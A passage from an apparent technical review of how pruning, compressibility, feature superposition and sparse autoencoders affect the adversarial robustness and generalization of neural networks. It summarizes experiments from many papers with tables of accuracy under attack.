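| Largest possible amplification | 1 | 5 |
| Upper bound from the theorem | 1 | 25 |

Random noise spreads over all 100 directions, so both matrices amplify it by about the same amount. But an attacker who aims at one of the four strong directions gets five times as much amplification.

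The bound is exact for the first matrix and five times too high for the second, where it exceeds the Frobenius norm, which the spectral norm can never do. The bound is loose because the proof replaces the sum of the singular values with √h times the Frobenius norm, which is accurate only if all h values are equal. With four equal values and the rest zero, the right factor is √4, which would make the bound 5. An appendix to the paper also proves a lower bound, which is exactly 1 for the first matrix and 5 for the second.

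Amplifying the attacker's change matters only if the layer amplifies the change more than it amplifies the image. Suppose an image of length 1 is spread evenly over the 100 directions. The first matrix leaves its length at 1. The second keeps only the part in the four strong directions, which has length 0.2, and multiplies it by 5, so the length is still 1. The second matrix therefore makes the attacker's change five times larger relative to the image. But if the image lay entirely in the four strong directions, the second matrix would amplify it fivefold too, and the attacker would gain nothing.

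The example keeps the Frobenius norm at 10, but pruning alone would lower it. Deleting 96 of the 100 equal singular values leaves four of size 1, so the largest amplification stays at 1. The evenly spread image shrinks to a length of 0.2, so the attacker still has a fivefold advantage. By this argument, the harm from deleting directions depends on how much of the image's signal they carried.

A compressible layer can also be full of redundant units. If a layer consists of 100 identical units, each with weights of length 1, its Frobenius norm is 10 and its only nonzero singular value is also 10, which makes it as compressible as a layer can be. If the next layer averages these units, deleting 99 of them and giving the remaining one the full weight leaves the network's function unchanged, so it is just as easy to attack. The theorem is therefore a reason to prefer layers whose units respond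 to many different directions with similar strength, but not a reason to keep exact copies.

A similar theorem covers attackers who can change every pixel by up to some small amount. As in Moayeri and colleagues' linear model, the harm depends on the sum of the weights' absolute values, so a layer is more exposed when a few units have much larger sums than the others. Sparsity within a unit reduces this exposure. A unit whose weight vector has length 1 might have 100 weights of 0.1, which add up to 10, or four weights of 0.5, which add up to 2.

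For a whole network, Barsbey and colleagues multiply the layers' bounds, then correct for cases where one layer's strong output directions may not match the next layer's strong input directions. In a classifier with two categories, the result is an upper limit on how much an attack can raise the average loss.

### Attacks on compressible networks

This bound was tested on a small network that separated the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, using versions with different numbers of nonzero singular values in the hidden layers. The bound was about ten times higher than the measured increase in loss, but the correlation between the two was 0.947. It therefore ranked versions of this one network well, but it doesn't predict how much damage an attack will do.

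Most of their other experiments also used networks that nobody had pruned. They trained versions of the same network to be more or less compressible, then attacked each one whole. They made the networks compressible in several ways:

- Nuclear norm regularization penalizes the sum of a layer's singular values.
- Group lasso penalizes the sum of the lengths of the units' weight vectors, which pushes whole units toward zero.
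- Low-rank factorization limits the number of nonzero singular values from the start of training.

The two penalties also shrink the weights, which makes the network amplify input changes less. To isolate the effect of concentration, the researchers reset each layer's Frobenius norm to a fixed value at every training step in their fully connected networks. With this control, accuracy under attack fell as the networks became more compressible. In ResNet-18, they instead used ordinary weight decay and a version of group lasso that is unaffected by the overall size of the weights. Standard group lasso slightly improved robustness at very low strengths, which they attribute to the shrinking weights, but reduced it at higher strengths.

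In an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, 100 attacks spread over all 20 leading singular directions. In a compressible version, the attacks concentrated on a few directions and changed the layer's output more relative to the original image. The attacker doesn't need to know the weights to find a strong direction. On one image, an attack with access to them settled on one within six steps, while an attack that tried random changes and moved toward those that raised the loss took about 200.

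Barsbey and colleagues then applied the penalty on whole units while fine-tuning two pretrained transformers, a standard vision transformer (ViT) on CIFAR-10 and a Swin transformer on photographs of house numbers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The attacker could change each pixel by at most 2 of 255 brightness levels.

| Penalty strength | ViT, clean | ViT, attacked | Swin, clean | Swin, attacked |
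|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0 | 38.3 | 88.9 | 38.4 |
| 0.005 | 92.1 | 36.9 | 88.7 | 35.7 |
| 0.01 | 89.3 | 21.9 | 88.0 | 32.6 |
| 0.05 | 87.3 | 12.3 | 88.1 | 15.5 |
| 0.1 | 82.9 | 11.1 | 87.5 | 8.3 |

Across the range of penalties, the Swin transformer lost 1.4 points on clean images and 30 points under attack. At the weakest penalty shown, neither network lost much.

The researchers also used the penalty while fine-tuning CLIP, a model that matches images to descriptions, on captioned photographs. They then had it sort ImageNet photographs into categories without further training. Stronger penalties again lowered its accuracy under attack.

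Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack overall, but the more compressible networks still did worse. The weakness also carried over to new tasks. When the researchers trained a compressible ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, froze its features and fitted a new final layer for CIFAR-10, the resulting classifier was easier to attack.

Universal adversarial examples test the mechanism more specifically. An attacker usually designs a change for one image, but a universal change makes the network err on many. If a network strongly amplifies the same few directions for any image, one change aligned with them should work on many images. Barsbey and colleagues made some networks more compressible at a fixed Frobenius norm, and raised the Frobenius norm of others without any compressibility penalty. Both treatments made the networks easier to attack one image at a time, but only compressibility also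 made them vulnerable to universal changes. In a separate experiment that supports the same explanation, training against universal attacks left the dominant units much more equal in strength than training against ordinary attacks did.

### What happened after pruning

Barsbey and colleagues tested how compressibility affects actual pruning. They adversarially trained two ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, adding a penalty to one to make it compressible, then removed growing shares of filters from both.

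Without pruning, the ordinary network was more accurate than the compressible one, both on clean images and under attack, and no pruned network did better. But as pruning increased, the ordinary network lost accuracy quickly, while the compressible one lost considerably less. Someone who has to remove many filters may therefore get a more robust result from the compressible network, even though it was easier to attack before pruning.

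As the researchers pruned more filters and then fine-tuned the network, accuracy under attack fell much faster than accuracy on clean images, even when the fine-tuning data included adversarial examples. They attribute this to the fine-tuning, which can make the remaining weights more uneven. A smaller network may also have more trouble learning to resist attacks.

Two changes to the procedure made the pruned networks more accurate on both clean and attacked images. The researchers removed filters until each layer had lost about the same share of its total weight, rather than removing the same share of filters from every layer. During training, they also penalized differences in strength among the top 5% of each layer's filters, which kept the layer compressible without letting one or two filters dominate it.

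### The number of parameters needed for a smooth fit

A theorem about parameter counts seems to offer a more general argument against pruning. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, asked how many adjustable parameters a model needs to fit noisy data smoothly, meaning with a small Lipschitz constant. A model can generally fit n examples with about n parameters. They proved that a smooth fit takes about n × d parameters, where d is the number of input dimensions. More exactly, if a model with p parameters fits its training labels more closely than the noise in them should allow, then

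Lipschitz constant ≳ √(nd/p)

leaving out logarithmic terms and a factor that depends on the noise. The main argument has four steps:

1. In many high-dimensional distributions, a smooth function takes nearly the same value at almost every typical input. Mathematicians call this property isoperimetry.
2. A single function with Lipschitz constant L therefore has only a tiny chance, at most about exp(−nd/L²), of matching n random labels.
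3. A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) functions that differ noticeably from one another.
4. For at least one of them to match the labels, p has to be at least about nd/L². Solving for L gives the law.

In the version for sparse networks, the number of nonzero weights replaces p, apart from a logarithmic factor. Pruning 90% of the weights therefore raises the minimum by a factor of about √10, or 3.2. The law also applies to distillation, unless the original network is exponentially large.

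The law doesn't measure redundancy, however. Suppose an engineer replaces every hidden unit with two copies and halves the weights on their outputs. The network still computes the same function and has the same Lipschitz constant, but it has at least about twice as many parameters, so the law's minimum for that constant falls. The law also gives the same minimum for two networks with the same number of parameters, even if one is full of copies and the other has no overlapping features. The law gives only a minimum, and having enough parameters does not ensure that training will find a smooth function.

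The law also requires noisy labels and a network that fits some of that noise. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training earlier can avoid the law's conclusion. The inputs must also have the isoperimetry property or come from a mixture of distributions that do. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) finds that for general distributions, about n parameters may be enough. Bubeck and Sellke mainly studied squared error, but according to *Does Order Matter* (2026), Das and colleagues have extended the law to common classification losses.

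Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with real results but call the comparison highly speculative. The MNIST training set has 60,000 images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, but the images vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways. Assuming 15 to 150 effective dimensions, they estimate that a robust fit takes roughly 1 to 10 million parameters. In earlier experiments by other researchers, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. Their rough estimate is much closer to these results than 60,000, the number of parameters expected if the network only had to fit the labels.

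### When sparsity helped

In *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018) pruned digit and CIFAR-10 classifiers in rounds, retraining after each one. Moderate pruning made the networks harder to attack, but robustness dropped past a certain sparsity, sometimes before accuracy on clean images did.

Penalizing the units' activity instead of removing weights gave a similar pattern. In one digit classifier, accuracy under attack rose from 28.6% to 39.9% as the share of inactive units feeding the final layer rose from 45% to 76%, then fell to 21.0% when 95% of those units were inactive. Accuracy on clean digits stayed between 98.0% and 98.3%.

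Guo and colleagues explain the benefit with a theorem showing that setting weights to zero at random lowers an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, because less total weight is left to amplify a change in the input. This doesn't contradict Barsbey and colleagues, who tried to keep the overall size of the weights from affecting their comparisons. Pruning can make the weights smaller overall and concentrate what remains in fewer places, and these have opposite effects on sensitivity.

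The kind of sparsity also matters. Guo and colleagues removed scattered weights, which can leave every unit in place with fewer connections. In an experiment by Barsbey and colleagues, a penalty on individual weights offset the harm from a few dominant units when the attacker could change every pixel slightly, but it didn't offset the harm from a few dominant singular directions.

Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number*, tried to explain why the benefit disappears at high sparsity. A matrix's condition number is its largest singular value divided by its smallest. It limits how much a layer can enlarge a change to an image relative to the image itself. The worst case occurs when the image lies in the direction the layer amplifies least and the change lies in the direction it amplifies most. Heavy pruning can leave some singular values at or near zero,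 which makes the condition number enormous.

They added a penalty meant to keep the condition number down while training sparse networks on adversarial examples. With 95% of the weights removed, the penalty raised a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy under a strong set of attacks from 45.6% to 53.5%. But the penalty acts on the Frobenius norm, which can be reduced by shrinking every weight in a matrix by the same factor, and this leaves the condition number unchanged. The gain could have come from smaller weights rather than a lower condition number.

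Feng and colleagues also report that accuracy under one attack rose from 68.7% to 72.8% as sparsity went from zero to 90%, while competing methods lost accuracy. In their main results, however, accuracy at 90% sparsity was only 57.6% for the same architecture, dataset and type of attack. The two experiments may have used different forms of adversarial training, but the gap makes the size of the benefit hard to judge.

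### Pruning designed for robustness

Robustness-aware methods choose which weights to remove based on how removing them affects performance under attack, and they usually include adversarial training. One of them, HYDRA, gives every weight an importance score, trains the scores on adversarial examples, and removes the lowest-scoring weights. *HYDRA* (2020) reports that accuracy under attack falls faster than clean accuracy as sparsity increases, although it falls more slowly in larger networks.

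*Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 26 such methods and retested those with usable code. Many of the original evaluations had relied on a single attack. The retests used AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, and accuracies were 1.7 to 6.4 points lower than the original papers had reported for the same or similar sparsities. Guo and colleagues' results need the same caution because they predate AutoAttack.

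The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. HARP also learns how much to remove from each layer, and RADMM gradually pushes weights toward the required sparsity before deleting the smallest. LAMP uses a rule that takes little compute to set a different sparsity for each layer.

| Pruning method | Before pruning | 90% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 49.5 | 45.4 | 45.5 |
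| HYDRA | 46.9 | 43.3 | 38.8 |
| RADMM | 44.4 | 43.7 | 37.2 |
| Smallest weights | not reported | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Smallest weights, with LAMP | not reported | 42.2 | 37.0 |

Piras and colleagues also give starting accuracies for two other methods. At 90% sparsity, all five methods had lost 0.7 to 4.1 points of accuracy under attack on this network, though HARP's accuracy on clean images rose from 81.3% to 83.1% at 99% sparsity. In other tests, some methods gained accuracy under attack. HYDRA gained a point when it removed 90% of the weights of VGG-16, and HARP gained about three on a ResNet-18 trained on house numbers.

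Much of the benefit of a robustness-aware method may come from how it divides the pruning among layers. Adding LAMP to simple magnitude pruning recovered 7 points at 99% sparsity, which brought it close to HYDRA and RADMM. The ranking of methods also depends on the size of the attack. Among three of the strongest methods, HARP did best against very small changes to the input and HYDRA did best against large ones.

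Barsbey and colleagues examined HARP and a second pruning method, which rearranges groups of filters without adversarial training. Neither method is designed to limit how much a layer can amplify a change in its input, but layers pruned with either one amplified changes less than layers pruned with simpler methods. This fits the idea that pruning is safer when it leaves no unit much stronger than the rest, though two methods are too few to establish it.

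## When fewer features make a network more robust

A layer may also be easy to attack because it stores too many features. In superposition, a layer holds more features than it has dimensions, so their directions must overlap, and reading one feature picks up a little of the others. If attackers exploit this overlap, removing features should make a network harder to attack.

### Overlap and interference

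In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained very small networks to compress a list of features into a few numbers and then reconstruct the list. One network had to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were rarely zero, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon. The network can let features overlap when they are rarely active because they then seldom interfere with each other.

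The effect of one feature on the reading of another is called interference. Suppose a layer with two units stores three unrelated features along directions of length 1:

- car: (1, 0)
- dog: (0, 1)
- clock: (0.71, 0.71)

The layer's activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature. A later layer reads a feature by multiplying the activation by that feature's direction, which gives

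reading of feature j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

where aⱼ is the feature's true value, vⱼ is its direction, and the sum runs over all the other features. If the car and dog values both rise from 0 to 0.1, the activation becomes (0.1, 0.1). The car and the dog each read 0.1, but the clock reads 0.71 × 0.1 + 0.71 × 0.1 = 0.14. The clock now has the highest reading of the three, although its true value is still zero.

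A network can filter out most interference by ignoring weak readings. If it ignores clock readings below 0.75, it ignores the 0.71 produced by a photograph of just a car. But a photograph containing both a car and a dog, each at 0.6, produces a clock reading of 0.85, which passes the filter. If such photographs are rare, these mistakes add little to the training loss, but an attacker can produce the combination on purpose.

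Overlap also lets an attacker move a reading further with a change of the same size. Changing the clock's own value by 0.14 moves its reading by 0.14. Changing the car by 0.07, the dog by 0.07 and the clock by 0.10 is a change of the same overall length, but it moves the clock's reading by 0.20. If n features are spread evenly over m dimensions, the best attack of this kind moves a reading √(n/m) times as far as it could without overlap. For 100 features in 20 dimensions, that is about 2.2 times as far.

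### Varying the amount of overlap

Elhage and colleagues also attacked their small networks by altering the inputs, limiting each change to a tenth of the average input's length. The networks' vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026).

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended this work with 30 networks that each reconstructed 100 features from 20 units. They varied how often the features were active across the networks, from always to 10% of the time. Networks with rarer features stored more of them per dimension and were easier to attack. With the attack that Elhage and colleagues had designed, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. The trend was similar with a more ordinary gradient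 attack, except for a dip in vulnerability among networks that stored their features in opposite pairs, which Gorton and Lewis could not explain.

The researchers then trained new networks on a mixture of clean and adversarial inputs. At the same feature frequency, these networks stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary ones, and in the paper's illustrated examples, the average interference was about half as large. This experiment partly addresses a weakness of the first, where changing how often features were active also changed the test data. But the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their number of features per dimension would predict, so other factors must also affect robustness.

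The arrangement of the features matters too, and Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out how. Their small networks receive evidence for several classes, compress it into fewer dimensions, and choose the class with the most evidence. To make the network answer k instead of j, the most efficient attack changes each piece of evidence i in proportion to

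vᵢ · (w_k − w_j)

where vᵢ is the direction in which the network stores that evidence and w_k and w_j are the directions along which it reads the two classes. Take the car, dog and clock as classes, each stored and read along the same direction. For an attack that turns a car into a dog, the clock's share is 0.71 × (−1) + 0.71 × 1 = 0, so the attacker leaves the clock evidence alone. If the clock's direction were (0.71, −0.71), its share would be −1.41, and the attacker would lower the clock evidence sharply. The number of features and dimensions is the same in both cases.

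A standard gradient attack found nearly the same changes that this formula predicts (a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction). The formula also helps explain why an attack designed for one network often works on another. When correlations in the training data pushed separately trained networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% of attacks transferred, compared with only 5% when the data left the arrangement free.

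When the networks had as many dimensions as classes, they stored the classes at right angles to each other. In 1,000 attempts, no attack changed a network's answer without also changing which class really had the most evidence. The table gives the percent accuracy under attack, which is also lowered by mistakes the networks would have made without an attack.

| Size of the layer | One class per dimension | Two per dimension | Three per dimension | Four per dimension |
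|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7 | 75.8 | 31.0 | 11.1 |
| Five dimensions | 92.0 | 87.2 | 59.0 | 33.5 |

### Robust and non-robust features

An older explanation of adversarial examples than superposition concerns which features a network uses, rather than how it stores them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) divides the features that predict a label into two kinds. A robust feature still predicts the label after an attacker has made the worst change allowed. A non-robust feature predicts it on unaltered images, but a tiny change can make the feature point to the wrong label. Suppose a faint texture in car paint measures 0.1 in photographs of cars and −0.1 in all others. The texture identifies cars perfectly, but an attacker who can change it by 0.2 can reverse its sign, and a person may not see any difference.

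To show that such features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues altered images so that a network mistook them for another class, then labelled them with that wrong class. A new network trained on these images still classified ordinary photographs correctly far more often than chance, even though its training labels look wrong to a person. Gorton and Lewis think superposition could explain this as well, because an attack that works through interference activates combinations of features that are themselves useful. Stevinson and colleagues add that the same feature may be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with the directions that determine the network's answer.

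Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, combined the two explanations in a network like Gorton and Lewis's, with 100 features and 20 units. He multiplied 30 features by 6.0 and called them robust, and multiplied the other 70 by 0.2 and called them non-robust. He trained networks at four levels of sparsity, with and without adversarial examples. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at every level, while the ordinary network kept all 100 features at the two highest levels. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition because it discards non-robust features, which leaves fewer to store.

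The experiment's design made the exact match likely. The attack budget was a tenth of the average input length, which in these settings was roughly five to seven times the largest value a weak feature could take, so an attacker could overwhelm any weak feature. The networks were also trained on squared error, so ignoring a weak feature increased the loss only about 1/900 as much as ignoring a strong one. Elimadi had also chosen the four sparsity levels from the range in which adversarially trained networks consistently dropped more features. The result shows that adversarial training can sort features by strength when the strengths differ thirty-fold, but useful features in photographs probably don't divide so clearly into strong and weak.

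### Features tied to single concepts

Reducing overlap may also help against ordinary noise. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared ordinary features with features that each respond mostly to one concept. They pretrained a ResNet-18 without labels, teaching it to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same photograph. To get single-concept features, they either forbade negative outputs during pretraining, which leaves most features at zero for any given image, or rewrote the ordinary network's features with a sparse autoencoder. They then froze the features, replaced some of the training labels with wrong ones, and trained a linear classifier on the features. The table gives accuracy in percent on a 100-category version of ImageNet.

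| Features | All labels correct | 50% wrong | 90% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8 | 56.4 | 34.4 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 66.2 | 59.7 | 45.9 |
| No negative outputs | 66.7 | 62.3 | 48.1 |

Even when 90% of the labels are wrong, the right label is the most common one in each category, because the wrong ones are spread over 99 alternatives. A classifier can therefore learn the right answer if it doesn't fit the noise, and single-concept features seem to make the noise harder to fit.

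Zhang and colleagues also tested changed inputs, a different problem from wrong training labels, by training classifiers on clean images and adding noise to the test images. Single-concept features again gave higher accuracy, and their advantage grew as the noise increased. The main experiments did not include adversarial attacks.

Without label noise, the advantage disappeared, and ordinary features did slightly better on both datasets, by 0.1 to 1.7 points. In a toy model with 40 features and 20 dimensions, overlapping features also did better on clean data, because they captured more concepts, but they did worse when either the labels or the inputs were noisy. A calculation with two features in one dimension shows the same pattern for label noise. The network can store x₁ alone or the overlapping combination x₁ − x₂. The combination separates the two classes better when the labels are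 correct, but x₁ alone is at least as good when a quarter or more of them are wrong.

Evidence from language models is mixed. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model on two datasets, using a method that keeps many of the values inside the update at zero. A second model then scored its answers for harmfulness (lower is better). When the task was classifying the sentiment of sentences, the average score was 3.5 with this method, 7.9 with ordinary fine-tuning, and 4.8 before any fine-tuning. But on a dataset of general instructions, the two methods scored almost the same (6.0 and 6.1). Shi and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues in which classifiers trained on sparse autoencoder features did worse on average than ordinary logistic regression, both with wrong labels and under distribution shift.

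### Tests in image classifiers

Researchers know every feature in a toy model because they put it there, but they have to estimate the features in a trained image classifier. Nobody has a clean way to reduce superposition in a trained classifier without changing anything else, either.

Gorton and Lewis therefore tested only whether adversarial training reduces superposition, using ResNet-18 classifiers that other researchers had trained against attacks of increasing size. They fitted sparse autoencoders to each network. For the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. But a network whose activations vary in fewer ways would also be easier to reconstruct, whether or not its features overlap. In a separate test, a strong attack raised the average number of active autoencoder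 features in the last stage from 126 to 351. Interference would produce this kind of increase, but a comparison with random changes of the same size would make the evidence stronger.

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) got a different answer by counting features differently. They calculate each autoencoder feature's share of the total activation, take the entropy H of those shares, and use e^H as the effective number of features. Four features with equal shares count as 4, while four with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% count as about 2.6.

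By this measure, adversarial training sometimes increased the number of features. In small networks trained to separate two classes, the number as much as doubled. With ten classes, it fell by up to 60%. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it fell by up to half in the early layers but rose as much as fourfold in the deep ones. When Bereska and colleagues made the network a quarter as wide, the increase in the deep layers disappeared. They suggest that networks with spare capacity become robust by adding protective features, while those without it do so by dropping features. Their counts depend on the quality of the autoencoders, so the counts are more useful for comparing networks than as literal totals. Still, a network can evidently become more robust without losing features.

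Stevinson and colleagues controlled overlap directly, but only in one layer. They trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output and varied that layer's width from two dimensions to ten, the number of classes. As the layer widened, the average overlap between class directions fell from 0.61 to 0.12. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Width of the narrow layer | Clean images | Corrupted images | Attacked images |
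|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6 | 50.2 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 78.2 | 66.5 | 12.9 |
| 5 | 87.5 | 74.8 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 89.1 | 77.2 | 13.8 |

In the narrowest layer, the overlaps between classes predicted well which other classes an attack would also disturb (a correlation of 0.89), but in the widest layer the correlation was only 0.16. The mechanism from the toy model therefore operates in a real classifier when overlap is severe.

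But removing most of the overlap hardly improved accuracy under attack. Accuracy on corrupted images rose along with clean accuracy while accuracy under attack stayed low, so Stevinson and colleagues conclude that a lack of capacity doesn't explain the vulnerability. Judging by the same results, overlap in the final layer doesn't seem to explain most of it either. With ten dimensions, the attacker presumably used weaknesses elsewhere in the network, perhaps including overlap in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, and say that other causes may matter more in networks with plenty of capacity. Shi and colleagues likewise consider the link established in controlled examples but unresolved for deep networks in general.

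### Fragile cues and reliable spares

Even if the toy models describe real networks perfectly, they don't show that redundant features are harmful. In both Gorton and Lewis's networks and Elimadi's, every feature varies independently of the others, so a network that drops one loses information that no other feature supplies. Adversarial training in these models removes features that do more harm under attack than good, which is different from removing a second reliable way to reach the same answer.

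A small car detector illustrates the difference. It averages its cues and outputs "car" if the average is above zero. When a car is present, wheels and windows each measure 1, but paint texture measures only 0.1, so the network multiplies it by 10. An attacker can change each measurement by 0.2, and long grass can reduce the wheel measurement to zero.

| Cues | Familiar photograph | Under attack | Wheels hidden |
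|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Wheels and texture | 1 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Wheels and windows | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

All three detectors give the same score on familiar photographs. Removing the texture corrects the answer under attack, as expected from the argument for fewer features, but it also removes the only backup when the wheels are hidden. Removing the windows also loses the backup, and it has no benefit. (If the attack were instead limited by the total length of the change, removing the windows would make it more effective, as in Moayeri and colleagues' linear model.) A pruning method that uses only familiar photographs therefore has no basis for choosing between the two deletions.

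Compression can help an attacker by concentrating a layer's sensitivity in a few directions, and it may also do so by increasing the overlap between features. The argument for fewer features assumes that the number of dimensions stays the same, but structured pruning removes units, and low-rank approximation removes directions. Deleting the second unit from the layer that stores cars, dogs and clocks would erase the dog feature and leave the car and clock features pointing the same way. In Stevinson and colleagues' small networks, accuracy under attack was 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions but 11.1% with eight classes in two. Regularization can have a similar effect. When they increased weight decay in a vision transformer without a narrow layer, the number of dimensions its final representation effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between class overlaps and the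 pattern of attacks rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

Redundancy and superposition may compete for the same capacity. Bereska and colleagues trained small networks with increasing amounts of dropout, which encourages a network to spread each feature over several units. The effective number of features fell by up to half, and accuracy fell too. The drop was sharpest in narrow networks. They suggest that the extra copies used up capacity and displaced less important features. If so, removing fragile features might free capacity for extra copies of reliable ones, but the experiment did not test whether the networks became more robust.

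## Robustness of sparse, interpretable representations

Sparse autoencoders make a network's activations easier to read, but the description they produce might leave out features that matter only on unfamiliar inputs. People who rely on that description could then misjudge the network, and the network could fail if it has to run on the description instead of its original activations.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

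Most sparse autoencoders for language models work on the residual stream. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word), and each layer reads this list and adds to it. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, describe the basic method, which takes one such list, x, and processes it as follows:

1. Encode. Multiply x by a matrix of weights W, add a bias b, and set negative results to zero. This gives the code z = ReLU(Wx + b), which has one number for each feature in the dictionary.
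2. Keep only a few features. Training pushes most of the numbers in z to zero. Some versions instead keep the k largest and set the rest to zero.
3. Decode. Multiply each active feature's value by that feature's direction and add the results. This gives a reconstruction, x̂ = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions.
4. Compare x̂ with x. The difference is the reconstruction error.

Training minimizes

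‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the feature values, and λ sets how strongly training favors sparse codes. The dictionary is much larger than the layer. For the language model Llama 3.1 8B, Suresh and colleagues used one with 65,536 features for 4,096 dimensions.

In the two-unit layer that stores cars, dogs and clocks, a clock with a value of 1 produces the activation (0.71, 0.71), but so do a car and a dog with values of 0.71 each. Both codes reconstruct the activation exactly, but the sparsity penalty is 1 for the clock and 1.42 for the pair, so training favors the clock. The clock is a good guess if cars and dogs seldom appear together, but it is wrong for a photograph of a car and a dog, even though the reconstruction error is still zero.

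Researchers can read the code or use it to replace x with its reconstruction, x̂. Reading the code leaves the model unchanged, although researchers may miss something. Replacing x removes features from the model itself, because later layers receive only what the code captured.

### Reading sparse features on new data

If sparse features match the concepts a model uses, a classifier built on them should carry over to new data better than a linear probe on the raw activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mostly with the language model Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared these sparse probes with five methods that used the raw activations.

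With plenty of training data, a sparse probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks. But adding sparse probes to the available methods slightly lowered average performance on test data, and sparse probes gave no average benefit when training data were scarce. Zhang and colleagues had found the opposite when they fine-tuned an image classifier on as little as a tenth of the training images. Single-concept features had lower training accuracy but higher validation accuracy, and this advantage grew as the training set shrank. However, Zhang and colleagues imposed the single-concept constraint during fine-tuning, while Kantamneni and colleagues analyzed a model that was already trained.

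Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes under distribution shift by training them on ordinary data and evaluating them on eight altered datasets. Three were in other languages, and others had misspelled names, cartoon characters in place of historical figures, or unusually hard examples.

The sparse probes often did worse here than logistic regression on the raw activations, possibly because they relied on spurious features. To test this, the researchers had one language model describe the top eight features for a task and another rank them by relevance, then dropped the least relevant ones. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences, with French sentences as the shifted test. The top-ranked feature responded to mentions of living rooms, and the bottom one to materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUC (where 0.5 is chance)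 by 0.024 on this task and by 0.052 on a logical entailment task. Both gains were much smaller than the drop caused by the shift.

The relevant living-room feature had itself failed on French sentences, where its AUC was 0.64, compared with 0.99 on English ones. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was most active in English and inactive in French. They concluded that spurious features were not the main cause.

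The feature selection method probably contributed. A feature for the French phrase would rarely be active in English sentences, so it would rank near the bottom and could not serve as a backup. A probe on the raw activations isn't limited to preselected features, so it can use whatever the English and French activations have in common.

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, where they looked for features that indicate whether a model can answer a question. They searched with 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a set of passages with questions that the passage may or may not answer. The best single features were about 80% accurate on SQuAD, compared with about 90% for a linear probe. They then tried other data, including equations with an undefined variable and questions about the ages of celebrities and unknown people.

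Results on the new data varied widely for both methods. A few of the top features did well on celebrities, where the linear probe did badly, but the top features did badly on yes-or-no questions. An earlier layer also had good features for equations, celebrities and yes-or-no questions, but the search on SQuAD had not selected them. Combining several features improved accuracy on SQuAD but didn't beat the best single feature elsewhere. The dictionary therefore contained useful features that the search missed because it used data from one source. Pruning on clear photographs can miss useful features for the same reason.

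### New combinations of known concepts

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) simulated activations from known concepts in superposition to check whether sparse codes find the right concepts. They left certain combinations of concepts out of the training data. For instance, concept 1 might appear with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, but never 1 with 3. A classifier had to tell whether concept 1 was strong. It could do well in training by partly relying on concept 2, but this would fail when concept 1 appeared with concept 3.

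Both sparse autoencoders and linear probes had trouble with the new combinations, though the problem was solvable. When the researchers gave an algorithm the true dictionary and had it search for the best sparse code for each input separately, a classifier on those codes was about 97% accurate, even with 10,000 concepts. When the algorithm also had to learn the dictionary, accuracy was 92% with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a linear probe.

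An autoencoder's encoder applies the same fixed formula to every input. Replacing it with the input-by-input search, while keeping the autoencoder's dictionary, hardly helped, because many of the dictionary's directions were substantially wrong and no method of inferring the code could make up for that. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is learning the dictionary. More training data didn't solve the problem for autoencoders, and with 5,000 concepts the alternative method also learned poor directions.

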